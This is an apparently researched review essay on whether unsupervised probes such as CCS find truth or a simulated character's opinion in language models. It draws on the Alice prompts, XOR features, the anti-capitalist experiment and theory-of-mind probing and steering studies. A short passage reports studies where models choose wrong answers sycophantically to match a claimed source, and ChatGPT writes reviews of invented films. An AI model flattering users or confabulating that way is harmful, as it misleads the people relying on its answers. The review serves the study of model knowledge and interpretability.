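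To test the claim, Marks took 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The names are only labels, and nobody expresses an opinion. Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the data and keeping 20% for testing. Marks chose to study the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" because it has no natural meaning.

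The probes recovered this exclusive-or with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as they did every other one that Marks checked, including the combination of "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed" at the end of random text. Marks conceded that Rohin had been right.

One version of the test repeated the toy calculation on a real network by copying the normalisation in CCS. Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". Afterwards no linear probe could detect whether a statement contained "not", but probes could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" with the name.

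The result doesn't show that the network uses the exclusive-or of "not" and the name, because Marks counts a feature as linearly represented if a probe can read it accurately. The exclusive-or was also much less salient than either "not" or the name. "Not" appeared on the first principal component of the activations and the name on the third, while the exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. This lower salience would explain why a truth probe trained on the Alice statements still worked well on the Bob statements.

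Low salience is less of an obstacle for a consistency probe than for a labelled one. Normalisation removes the appended answer, and pairing cancels everything the halves have in common, so the simple features drop out, leaving the products. The agreement feature therefore only has to be more prominent than the match between the answer and the review.

### Where the combinations come from

Marks, Shah and others proposed several explanations, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. The simplest is chance. A network mixes its inputs through many layers, and with thousands of activations, some direction may happen to follow any given combination of inputs. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the network's weight matrices. Probes could still read the name and the "not" from the shuffled network, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two was no better than 75%.

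That figure is the baseline, because a probe that reads "either" instead of exclusive-or needs no extra direction and is right in three of the four cases, or 75%. The shuffled network therefore showed no sign of the combination, which suggests that the combination depends on something the real network learned.

Fabien Roger, another researcher in the discussion, ran a small simulation which suggests that exclusive-ors could still become readable by chance. Roger passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten layers with random weights. Exclusive-ors became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Real networks do hold redundant copies of many features, though perhaps not enough copies for this to happen.

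The explanation that Marks considered most likely, without much conviction, starts from useful combinations. For features coded as 0 or 1,

$$a \text{ XOR } b = a + b - 2\,(a \text{ AND } b).$$

A network probably has a feature for Michael Jordan, which is on when the first name is Michael *and* the last name is Jordan. A probe can then read the exclusive-or of the two names without the network having a separate feature for it. No similar feature exists for "Alice" and "not", but many features might be weakly related to their conjunction, and a probe could add these weak signals together. Marks found it hard to believe that this would give nearly perfect accuracy.

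Another proposal was interference. If the same parts of the network help compute two features, each comes out slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Or the network may compute many combinations in its early layers because the information that determines which ones will be needed isn't available yet. Shah thought usefulness and accident both played a part, and expected combinations of three or more features to be rarer.

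The finding may also be less general than it looked. One commenter tried to reproduce it on a different, unnamed model, using Amazon product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes identified the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the combination, so this result, which the commenter called low-confidence, looks more like a failure to find the effect than a weaker version of it.

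### Later evidence

*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports the idea that exclusive-ors can be a by-product of other computation. It studies a toy model of the problem of computing the AND of pairs of inputs. A linear probe can read the exclusive-or of two inputs from the model's neurons, but its weights must be about 2.4 times as large as for a single input, going by the published values. Labelled probes are usually trained with a penalty for large weights, which would favour the simple feature. The CCS probes of Farquhar and colleagues had no such penalty, and the simple features weren't available to them anyway, as explained above.

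The best evidence from real language models concerns an exclusive-or that is useful for them to compute. Whether "Paris is not in Japan" is true depends on whether the underlying proposition ("Paris is in Japan") is true and whether the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds. Schouten and Bloem searched Llama-2-7b for contrasting directions using city statements that varied in both respects. They found three directions at right angles to one another, for the truth of the sentence, the truth of the underlying proposition and the presence of "not".

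*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examined which of these is most salient in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", together with negated versions. It found the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest, without using information about which sentences were negated. This method is close to the principal-component probe, although the pairs are built differently.

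The direction it found had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the direction for the underlying proposition, where 1 would mean identical directions, but only 0.157 with the direction for the truth of the sentence. A probe based on it would get affirmative sentences right and tend to get negated ones backwards. Vicidomini saw such a reversal in an axis fitted only to affirmative sentences. It ranked a true affirmative sentence above a false one 98% of the time, but a true negated sentence above a false one only 8% of the time. Even without a character's opinion or an added random word in these sentences, the ordinary word "not" was enough to make something other than truth the most salient contrast.

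## Whether the probe found a belief or matching words

The agreement feature explains how the method can pick up Alice's opinion, but not why the network would compute whether her verdict matches the appended answer. In the body of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that the probes detect the opinion of a simulated character. But in a footnote to that sentence, they say they don't know whether the feature tracks Alice's beliefs. The results fit equally well with the hypothesis that it only registers whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word.

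### Three readings of the same result

The probe may be detecting whether the appended answer fits the network's representation of what Alice believes about the review. It may instead be detecting only whether the last word repeats an earlier one, which would have nothing to do with Alice.

A third possibility, the speaker reading, arises because the prompt says that everyone copies Alice's answers. If the network predicts that the speaker will copy Alice after "I think it is", the probe may only be detecting whether the appended answer matches that prediction.

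The film-review prompt makes word matching unusually easy. Apart from the review and Alice's verdict, nothing in it contains the word "positive" or "negative", so in most pairs one half ends in a word that has already appeared and the other ends in a new one.

The BoolQ prompt makes word matching harder. It asks "True or False?" before Alice gives her verdict, so both answers have already appeared, and her verdict is in lower case ("true") while the appended answer is capitalized ("True"). The unsupervised probes still found her opinion most of the time across datasets and models. This is evidence against the simplest word-matching explanation, that the network only detects whether a word has appeared before. But a network could still ignore the capitals and compare the answer with the most recent "true" or "false".

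### Prompts that would tell them apart

Three changes to the film-review prompt would separate the readings. The table gives what an unsupervised probe should return in each case.

| Change to the prompt | Belief reading | Word-match reading | Speaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives her verdict in other words ("Alice thinks the reviewer enjoyed it") | Alice's opinion | Something else, perhaps the review's sentiment | Alice's opinion |
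| The prompt says that Alice only guesses | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion | Probably the review's sentiment |
| The prompt says that the speaker disagrees with Alice about a random half of the reviews | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion | The speaker's answer |

The speaker has to disagree with Alice at random. If the speaker contradicted her about every review, the speaker's answers would sort the reviews into the same two groups as her opinions, and all three readings would predict the same result. If the two disagree on 200 of 400 reviews, a probe that tracks Alice would match her verdict 400 times and the speaker's answer 200 times, while a probe that tracks the speaker would do the reverse. A prompt that called Alice *always* wrong would create the same problem, so in the table she guesses instead.

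Nobody appears to have run these three controls on a consistency probe, though several experiments come close to one of them.

### The nearest things to a control

The mathematics test by Canavan and colleagues resembles the paraphrase. The professor's opinion is a number, but the appended answer is "True" or "False", so the two can't match as words. To relate them, the network has to find which solution reaches the professor's number and work out which answer that favours. Most methods still lost over 10 points of accuracy, so an opinion can interfere without repeating the answer word. But word matching could still help the network find the solution, because the professor's number appears in it.

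Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to what a text implies, using texts that mention no particular person. In one dataset, each text gives a school science question, then some premises, then an answer, with the premises and the answer each labeled correct or incorrect. They trained an unsupervised variant of CCS on Llama-2-7b, using texts with every premise labeled correct. On new questions of the same kind, the probe's average probability was 0.86 for answers the premises support and 0.18 for answers they contradict. The premises are labeled "correct" in both cases, so repetition of that word can't explain the gap. When the premises were labeled incorrect, the averages moved to 0.54 and 0.46.

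This makes it plausible that an unsupervised probe can follow the meaning of a text, but the experiment didn't test meaning against word matching. Every premise in the training texts was "correct", so normalisation would have removed a match with that word. It would also remove a match with Alice's verdict if she always gave the same one.

Schouten and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with results like the professor's. When they trained probes on texts without premises, putting random characters in place of a premise often changed the output about as much as the real premise did. An edit to the text can evidently change a probe's output even when the change doesn't depend on what the edit means.

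The evidence on reliability comes from models' answers, not from probes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, answered correctly on their own. They added a claim in favour of a wrong option and stated how often the claim's source had been right before. The models chose the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy rose.

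*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found nearly the opposite, that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect on the models' answers. Activations for prompts with different levels of expertise also overlapped, whereas those for prompts with opinions formed distinct clusters. The results may differ because an exact track record is a stronger cue than a claim to be an expert, and differences between the models may also contribute. Anyone who tries the control with an unreliable Alice should first check that her unreliability changes the model's own answers. If it doesn't, the speaker reading no longer predicts a switch to the review's sentiment, so the control can't show whether the probe found a belief or matching words.

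The speaker reading needs a similar check on the original prompt, because a model may not predict that the speaker will copy Alice even when the prompt says that everybody does. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Phi-3 classified 92% of the reviews correctly with Alice's opinion in the prompt. The two accuracies can add up to at most 150%, so its answers matched her opinion on at most 58% of the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues don't report how Chinchilla completed the prompt, so it is unclear whether Chinchilla predicted that the speaker would copy Alice, as the speaker reading requires.

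### Alice the anti-capitalist

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Alice a habit instead of a stated verdict. The task was to choose which of two topics matched a DBpedia text. Each prompt started with three examples that Alice had already answered. One was about an album, and the other two were about the companies Thai Beverage and Phase, which makes audio equipment or something similar.

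Alice answers all three correctly in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she gets only the album right, picking "Animal" for Phase and "Album" for Thai Beverage. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who gives the other answer "to avoid saying Company" and will do so again in the next example. A fourth text follows, and the prompt ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" in one half of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

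Half of the fourth texts were about companies, and the rest were about the other thirteen topics in the dataset. A probe that matches Alice's opinions is wrong about companies and right about everything else, so its overall accuracy is 50% whichever of its two groups is called true. The researchers therefore used only the texts on other topics to decide which group to call true. Accuracy on companies could then drop below 50%, reaching zero for a probe that matched Alice's opinions perfectly.

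With the ordinary prompt, the unsupervised probes of Chinchilla were accurate on both kinds of text. With the modified prompt, the 50 CCS runs split into two groups on the company texts, and almost half gave Alice's wrong answer. They did relatively well on the other topics, so they hadn't simply broken down.

Principal components and k-means were much less affected and stayed accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues think these methods were still sensitive to the change, because a plot of the activations showed four distinct clusters, one for each combination of the right choice and whether the text was about a company. But those clusters show only that being about a company had become a prominent feature, not that Alice's answer had.

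The T5 models gave weaker results. On T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies, with either prompt. A probe that could recognise companies but couldn't tell the other thirteen topics apart would get similar scores, so there is no sign that it followed Alice. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high for both kinds of text with both prompts. The researchers suspect that repeating Alice's attitude might have changed this, as repeating her stated verdicts did, but they didn't try it.

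### What Alice says and what she believes

Word matching in the footnote's sense can't explain the Chinchilla probes that followed Alice, because the prompt contains no verdict on the fourth text for her answer to match. To follow her, a probe has to combine which choice she gave, which choice is right, and whether the text is about a company. The probes showed no sign of this combination with the ordinary prompt, so Chinchilla probably computed it because of what the modified prompt says about Alice.

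However, it is odd to call this Alice's opinion. She knows that Thai Beverage is a company, which is why she avoids saying so. A probe that tracked her beliefs would therefore give the right answer about companies, just like a probe that tracked the truth. The probes that gave the wrong answer were tracking what she says.

Alice is also the speaker in this prompt, unlike in the film-review one, so the network should predict what she will say next. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the speaker reading than for the belief reading. In a later talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Vikrant Varma said about half of the probes would learn the anti-capitalist feature "rather than the truth feature". That describes the Chinchilla result correctly, but it doesn't show whether the feature is a belief.

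### Three smaller models

*Cluster-norm* repeated the anti-capitalist experiment on three other models and couldn't reproduce the result. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on companies even with the modified prompt. A few were near chance, but none came close to the zero accuracy that a probe following Alice would have.

The models' own answers were another matter. The same study let the models complete Alice's last answer themselves, with these accuracies:

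| | Companies, ordinary Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, ordinary Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B's answers | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B's answers | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2's answers | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |
| Principal-component probe on Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

With two choices, an accuracy of 17% means that Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer, as Alice would, for 83% of the company texts. Its accuracy on other topics also fell to about chance. Two of the three examples show Alice answering wrongly, so the model may have learned that she is often wrong in general, as well as wrong about companies.

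*Cluster-norm* suggests model size as the most likely reason for the different result. In Mistral-7B's activations, Alice's attitude was less salient than the correct choice. But her attitude changed the small models' answers, so they must have used it at some point. It may be hard to detect because the probe reads the activations after the choice appears, while the model's answer depends on the activations just before. The network could use Alice's habit to predict her choice and then carry little of that information forward.

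Mistral-7B usually had Alice give the wrong answer about companies, while the probes mostly returned the right one. The speaker reading therefore can't be true of consistency probes in general. A strong version of the belief reading, on which the probes pick up a character's view whenever the model simulates that character, can't be true either. Across the two studies, the anti-capitalist effect appeared in one model out of six, with one of the unsupervised methods, in fewer than half of its runs.

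### Professor Smith, with and without the professor

In all of these prompts, somebody's view differs from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts with no such view, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. The plain prompt gives a question and a possible answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.

The professor prompt opens by describing a Professor Smith who was told to interpret each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid falling for common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The literal prompt gives the same instructions without mentioning the professor. This text comes from the TruthfulQA paper, where it improved the answers models generated. Farquhar and colleagues used it word for word to avoid designing a prompt that would produce a particular result.

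On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes, especially principal components and k-means, did poorly with the plain prompt and better with either of the other two prompts. The instructions evidently helped even without the professor. The T5 models showed less of a pattern. Most probes of T5-11B were near chance, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the clearest difference was that k-means did best with the professor prompt.

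*Cluster-norm* repeated the comparison. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of its probes varied too much to support any conclusion, and its researchers thought that many of the questions were ambiguous. They got clearer results on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements that also includes many common misconceptions. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B:

| | Plain | Literal | Professor |
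|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The instructions alone added 7 points for CCS and 13 for the principal component, while naming the professor added 3 and 0. But removing the name doesn't necessarily remove the character, because instructions to say "I have no comment" when in doubt still suggest a careful person following them, and the network may represent that person's answers.

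*Cluster-norm* interprets the improvement as a change in the quality of the knowledge that the model simulates. The labelled probe suggests a simpler explanation. Its accuracy was 81% with all three prompts, so the information was there all along, and the instructions may only have made it more prominent. (The researchers trained a new probe for each prompt, so the information may have been in a different place each time.) The speaker reading also fits these results poorly, because the model's own answers got worse between the plain prompt and the professor prompt, while the unsupervised probes got better.

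Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to instructions like these, because they don't affect what the model knows. That is a little too strong, since an instruction to take questions literally can change which answer is right. For example, the right answer to what happens to someone who breaks a mirror depends on whether the question is about folklore or the world. Still, someone who wanted to know what Chinchilla believed would have no principled way to choose among the three prompts, and the choice considerably affects the result.

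### A search for mistaken political beliefs

The DeepMind researchers also looked for a clearer case of a probe finding somebody else's beliefs. They built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. If the network detected the stance, a probe might return those beliefs. This would have been more convincing than either experiment with Alice, because a person with that stance would believe the wrong answers, and no verdict in the text would reveal them. But the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and the researchers couldn't show that any probe had found such beliefs.

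They listed several possible reasons for the failure. Their hypothesis might be wrong. Chinchilla, which they used for most of this work, might have been too weak to detect the pattern, or their code might have had a bug. They considered both moderately likely. They thought it likely that the probes hadn't found a robust direction. The probes definitely generalised badly from the training statements to the statements used to interpret them, and that alone might explain the failure.

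In the PolitiFact test by Canavan and colleagues, most methods' predictions followed a claim's political leaning. A probe that calls claims of one leaning true and claims of the other false gives the same answers as a crude partisan. It could have found a representation of what a partisan believes, which is the result the DeepMind researchers had hoped for, or it may just be sorting the claims by leaning. Alice's verdict is ambiguous in the same way, except that there the probe may be responding to a repeated word instead of a topic.

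After their own search failed, the DeepMind researchers were only slightly less confident in their original hypothesis. Most of them still put its probability at about 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. They reasoned that the results were too messy to be strong evidence. That is fair, given the known fault in the experiment, but it means the results can't support the hypothesis either. Their confidence has to rest mostly on the conceptual argument that representing what people believe would help a model predict what they write.

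## Why a text predictor represents many people's beliefs

Millions of people who disagree with one another wrote the text that a language model is trained on. An author's beliefs partly determine what they write next, so a model that infers those beliefs from the text so far can predict the rest better than a model that assumes an average author.

Suppose that 60% of authors accept some claim, 40% deny it, and those who deny it are three times as likely to write the passage so far. The passage changes the odds of acceptance from 60:40 to 60:120, so the chance that this author accepts the claim falls to one third.

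Training scores a prediction by its cost in bits, which is $-\log_2 p$ if the model gave probability $p$ to what actually came next. Suppose the author is about to say whether the claim is true, and says what they believe. These are the costs of using the old figure and the new one:

| Estimated chance that the author accepts | Cost if the author denies the claim | Cost if the author accepts it | Average cost |
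|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits | 1.13 bits |
| One third | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |

The new estimate does worse when the author accepts the claim, but that happens only a third of the time. On average, it reduces the loss by about 0.21 bits. Training rewards reductions like this across an enormous amount of text.

The argument shows that information about an author's beliefs is useful, but it doesn't show what form that information takes in the network. A model could improve its predictions just as much by learning that texts with certain turns of phrase tend to deny the claim.

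*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which style can't help prediction. It trains a one-layer network on sequences that each contain two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Both facts are right in a proportion $\rho$ of the sequences and random in the rest. A network that uses the first fact to infer the kind of sequence can reduce its prediction loss on the second by up to $H_2(\rho)$ bits, where $H_2$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. This maximum is 1 bit if half the sequences are right and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

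The network first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed a direction in its activations that separated true sequences from false ones. A fact counts as true here if it is the version that appears most often in the training data, so the direction tracks whether an author agrees with most others.

It is less clear whether real falsehoods cluster in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report about several things that didn't happen would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

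### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies the argument to beliefs. It claims that a language model sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs and goals of a text's author, and of other people mentioned in the text. It also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's beliefs affect what the person writes.

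Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Once the network had processed five statements, a linear probe could tell the author's type from its activations with 98% accuracy. No reader could do much better, because some O-type articles look just like A-type or B-type ones at that point. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will pick all five statements from the same set about once in 16 articles.

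Andreas also started the network from its average state for A-type articles, and 89% of the text it then generated was A-type. The network had no consistent opinion of its own across articles, but it could continue text by any of the three kinds of author.

The closest real example in Andreas's survey is a network that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

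In the experiment with Alice, the sentiment of a film review served as the truth, but that sentiment is the reviewer's opinion of the film. The probes could return either that opinion or Alice's opinion of the review, since representing both can help a model predict text.

Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition if the people who wrote its training text have incompatible beliefs. The encyclopedia example makes this look more obvious than it is, because neither set of statements in it is the true one. By contrast, Ravfogel and colleagues' network had to memorise the usual facts before it could recognise an author who departed from them.

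### Simulators and role play

*Simulators* (janus, Conjecture, 2022) gives this picture a vocabulary that many researchers have adopted. It calls a model like GPT a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The simulator has no overall goal, though a prompt can get it to produce a character who does. A simulator relates to its simulacra roughly as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. The same laws govern a stone and a person, and it makes no sense to ask which of them the laws agree with.

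Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They suggest that we describe a chatbot as playing a character and use words such as "believes" for the character. They add that the model needn't settle on one character. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. It never chose an object, and in the same way it may be continuing a whole range of possible speakers. (The later persona selection model extends this line of thought to trained assistants.)

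These accounts have much the same consequence for a probe as Andreas's. They lead us to expect a model to represent what various people believe, with the prompt determining whose beliefs matter. But they are ways of describing a model, and don't show where in the activations to look.

### Spock reviews a film that doesn't exist

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* argues that the simulator account makes wrong predictions. The account predicts that a truthful character, such as Spock from *Star Trek*, would admit to never having heard of an invented film. But when asked for such characters' reviews of invented films, ChatGPT wrote the reviews.

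The proposed explanation is that, in the training data, most online replies to a question about a film come from people who have seen it, because people who haven't seen it rarely reply. People also rarely ask about films that don't exist. A system that predicts likely text will therefore answer a question about a film with a review, whoever is supposed to be writing it.

Defenders can reply that the model is simulating a skewed sample of people, those who have something to say about the film. They can also reply that it is simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional too, so there is no special reason to treat a world with Spock but without the film as the right one.

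Both replies are reasonable, but one defender concedes that such a reinterpretation is available in essentially every case, and an account that fits any output doesn't predict any particular one. The argument from prediction is stronger because it doesn't require characters to be realistic. On this argument, a model infers whatever about the author helps it predict the next word, and a text that opens as a film review almost certainly has an author who has seen the film. The beliefs the model represents as Spock's may therefore depend more on the kind of text than on Spock.

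### The author matters more than the people mentioned

The argument from prediction is strongest for the speaker, whose beliefs can affect every word that follows. The beliefs of a character who is only mentioned help predict the text only if it later reports what that character says or does, or if those beliefs influence the speaker. In the film-review prompt, Alice's opinion helps predict the next word only if the speaker is likely to agree with her.

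Some features exist only for certain prompts. A network might compute whether most people would accept a statement for almost any statement it reads, but it can compute whether Alice would agree only if Alice is in the prompt. A probe trained on plain film reviews can't find features that depend on the prompt in this way, and a different prompt may produce a different one. So we can't learn how many truth-like features the network can produce by counting them on one set of prompts.

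### Noor's milk pitcher

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looks for the beliefs of a character and of an all-seeing observer in the same activations. It uses BigToM, a set of short stories about people who do or don't notice a change. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

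The researchers added a statement about the milk to the end of each story and ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct. For every attention head (a component that moves information from one word to another), they trained one labelled probe to predict whether the statement is right according to the observer and another to predict whether it is right according to Noor:

| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Right for the observer | Right for Noor |
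|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

Many heads gave the observer's answer accurately. Most did no better than chance on Noor's, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80%. Noor's belief may be harder to read because it is an exclusive-or, like agreement with Alice in the earlier example. In the table, the observer's column depends only on the statement and the swap. Noor's also depends on whether she saw the swap, and neither piece of information predicts it alone.

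Since a probe can read such combinations even when a network makes no use of them, the interventions matter more than the accuracies. Zhu and colleagues picked the heads with the best probes and pushed their activations along various directions while Mistral answered questions about what the main character believes. These are its accuracies:

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
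|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "right for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "right for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "right for the character, wrong for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction, from a probe trained on both labels at once, clearly changed the model's answers. The direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suspect the observer's belief overpowered it.

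On another model, DeepSeek-7B, the best direction raised accuracy from 47% to 74% for characters who missed the change but lowered it from 73% to 63% for those who saw it. The share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. That share should have risen more if the model had become better at tracking what the character saw, so the direction seems more likely to be pushing the model towards the outdated answer.

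### Whose view is the observer's?

The "self" in the paper's title is the observer, whom Zhu and colleagues define as an omniscient spectator. But they also interpret the accurate probes as evidence that the model represents "its own belief status". Their experiment can't distinguish the spectator's belief from the model's own, because Mistral's only information about Noor's pitcher comes from the story. Every label would be the same whether it recorded the narrator's account, a careful reader's conclusion or the network's own view (if it has one). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reader's belief and the model's as the same when it describes the models as having a belief of their own "as omniscient reader of the test".

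A story that contradicts common knowledge could distinguish a probe for the narrator's view from a probe for what the network has learned about the world. If the narrator says that Noor lives in Paris, the capital of Italy, the first probe should label "Paris is in Italy" true and the second should label it false.

The observer probe may also have found a simple word match instead of a view. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 models. The probes read the observer's answer almost perfectly, usually from the first few layers, and with 95% accuracy even in a model with only 70 million parameters. A model that small probably doesn't understand much of the story. In Noor's story, the observer's answer is "yes" whenever the statement names the milk that the coworker put in, so matching words would be enough to get the answer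 right.

Bortoletto and colleagues checked for memorisation by training probes for the main character's beliefs on shuffled labels, and their accuracy stayed at chance. This control doesn't rule out a cue in the wording, because shuffling the labels would also make such a cue useless.

Probes could read the main character's beliefs only in the middle layers. Probe accuracy depended heavily on the model, at around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B, and it fell when random words came before the statement or when an irrelevant second statement was added. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a model that processes video also carry information about a main character's beliefs.

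Bortoletto and colleagues had more success with steering than Zhu and colleagues did. They computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations while it answered. With steering, the chat model of Llama-2-13B got both versions right for 91% of stories, up from 47%. Pushing the model towards one answer couldn't have produced that gain.

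But a direction that improves the answers isn't necessarily a belief direction. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) used the same kind of steering on Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on BigToM from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed that the steering had also increased activity associated with emotions.

### How a network looks up a belief

Later work has followed the computation itself. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters each fill a container. Say that Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and a question then asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers copied activations from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. In Llama-3-70B, the steps appear to be these:

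1. The network marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the matching entry and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It uses that mark to look back at the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

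The best evidence is for the separation of the last two steps. Suppose the answer should be "coffee", the second drink, and the researchers copy in activations from a story where the answer is "tea", the first drink. If they do this at the final word after layer 56, the model answers "tea". If they do it between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage the activations evidently carry "first drink" and not yet the name of any drink. The result was consistent across 80 test cases, all of which the model had answered correctly beforehand.

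If one character in the story can see what the other does, another lookup retrieves information about the observed character and adds it to what the observer knows.

On this account, the network works out what Carla believes when a question requires it, using information it stored while reading, rather than keeping a list of her beliefs as it reads. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

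The researchers found a small set of directions that encodes the colour and another, at the question, that determines whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. Swapping the first set between texts changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna, so that set doesn't distinguish her belief from reality. Swapping the second set switched the model's answer from the real colour to Anna's, or the reverse, in every case. Deleting the directions that select Anna's colour reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on her belief from 96% to zero.

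In one model, a linear probe on the activations at the colour word perfectly distinguished the colour Anna believed from the real one. But the swaps suggest that the model's answer depends on the directions at the question instead, so the probe alone would have given a misleading picture of how the model answers.

What a consistency probe finds therefore depends heavily on the words just before the measured activations. If the network retrieves Alice's view only to predict words that depend on it, the view may be prominent at one word and faint at the next. This fits the earlier suggestion that the smaller models used Alice's anti-capitalism only to predict her choice.

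Most of these models had some training as assistants, so their belief tracking may not come from text prediction. However, *Mechanist* (2026), an AI research system, identified "belief heads" in Pythia-1B that are involved in separating facts from what people believe, and traced how they formed while the model was learning to predict text.

### Old photographs and copied lists

This machinery may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first, Alice sees a food truck and leaves before it moves. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third, Python code copies a list and then changes the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all preserve an earlier state after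 the truck moves or the original list changes, but only the belief is held in a mind.

The researchers measured how much each attention head affected the answer when the correct answer changed to or from the old value. The pattern across heads was similar for all three tasks, with a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. They also took 22 heads that mattered for beliefs and pushed them along directions computed from each task. The photograph directions changed the answers about Alice 111% as much as the belief directions did, and the code directions 75% as much.

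So at least part of what looks like a representation of Alice's false belief is a more general signal that some record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues note that they haven't ruled out belief-specific circuits. Their stories follow three simple templates, so the model may use shortcuts that would fail on richer stories.

That last worry is common. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models, summarises earlier studies as finding that models are sensitive to what characters know, but less so than people, and that small changes easily disrupt this sensitivity. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that frontier models now match people on many of these tests, but that their performance still depends on the tests' format.

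The argument from prediction is compatible with a general mechanism. Keeping track of outdated records helps a model predict stories, captions and code, and training need not produce a separate mechanism for minds if a general one is enough. But a general mechanism makes it harder to justify calling whatever a probe finds in such a network a "belief".

### Room for thousands of features

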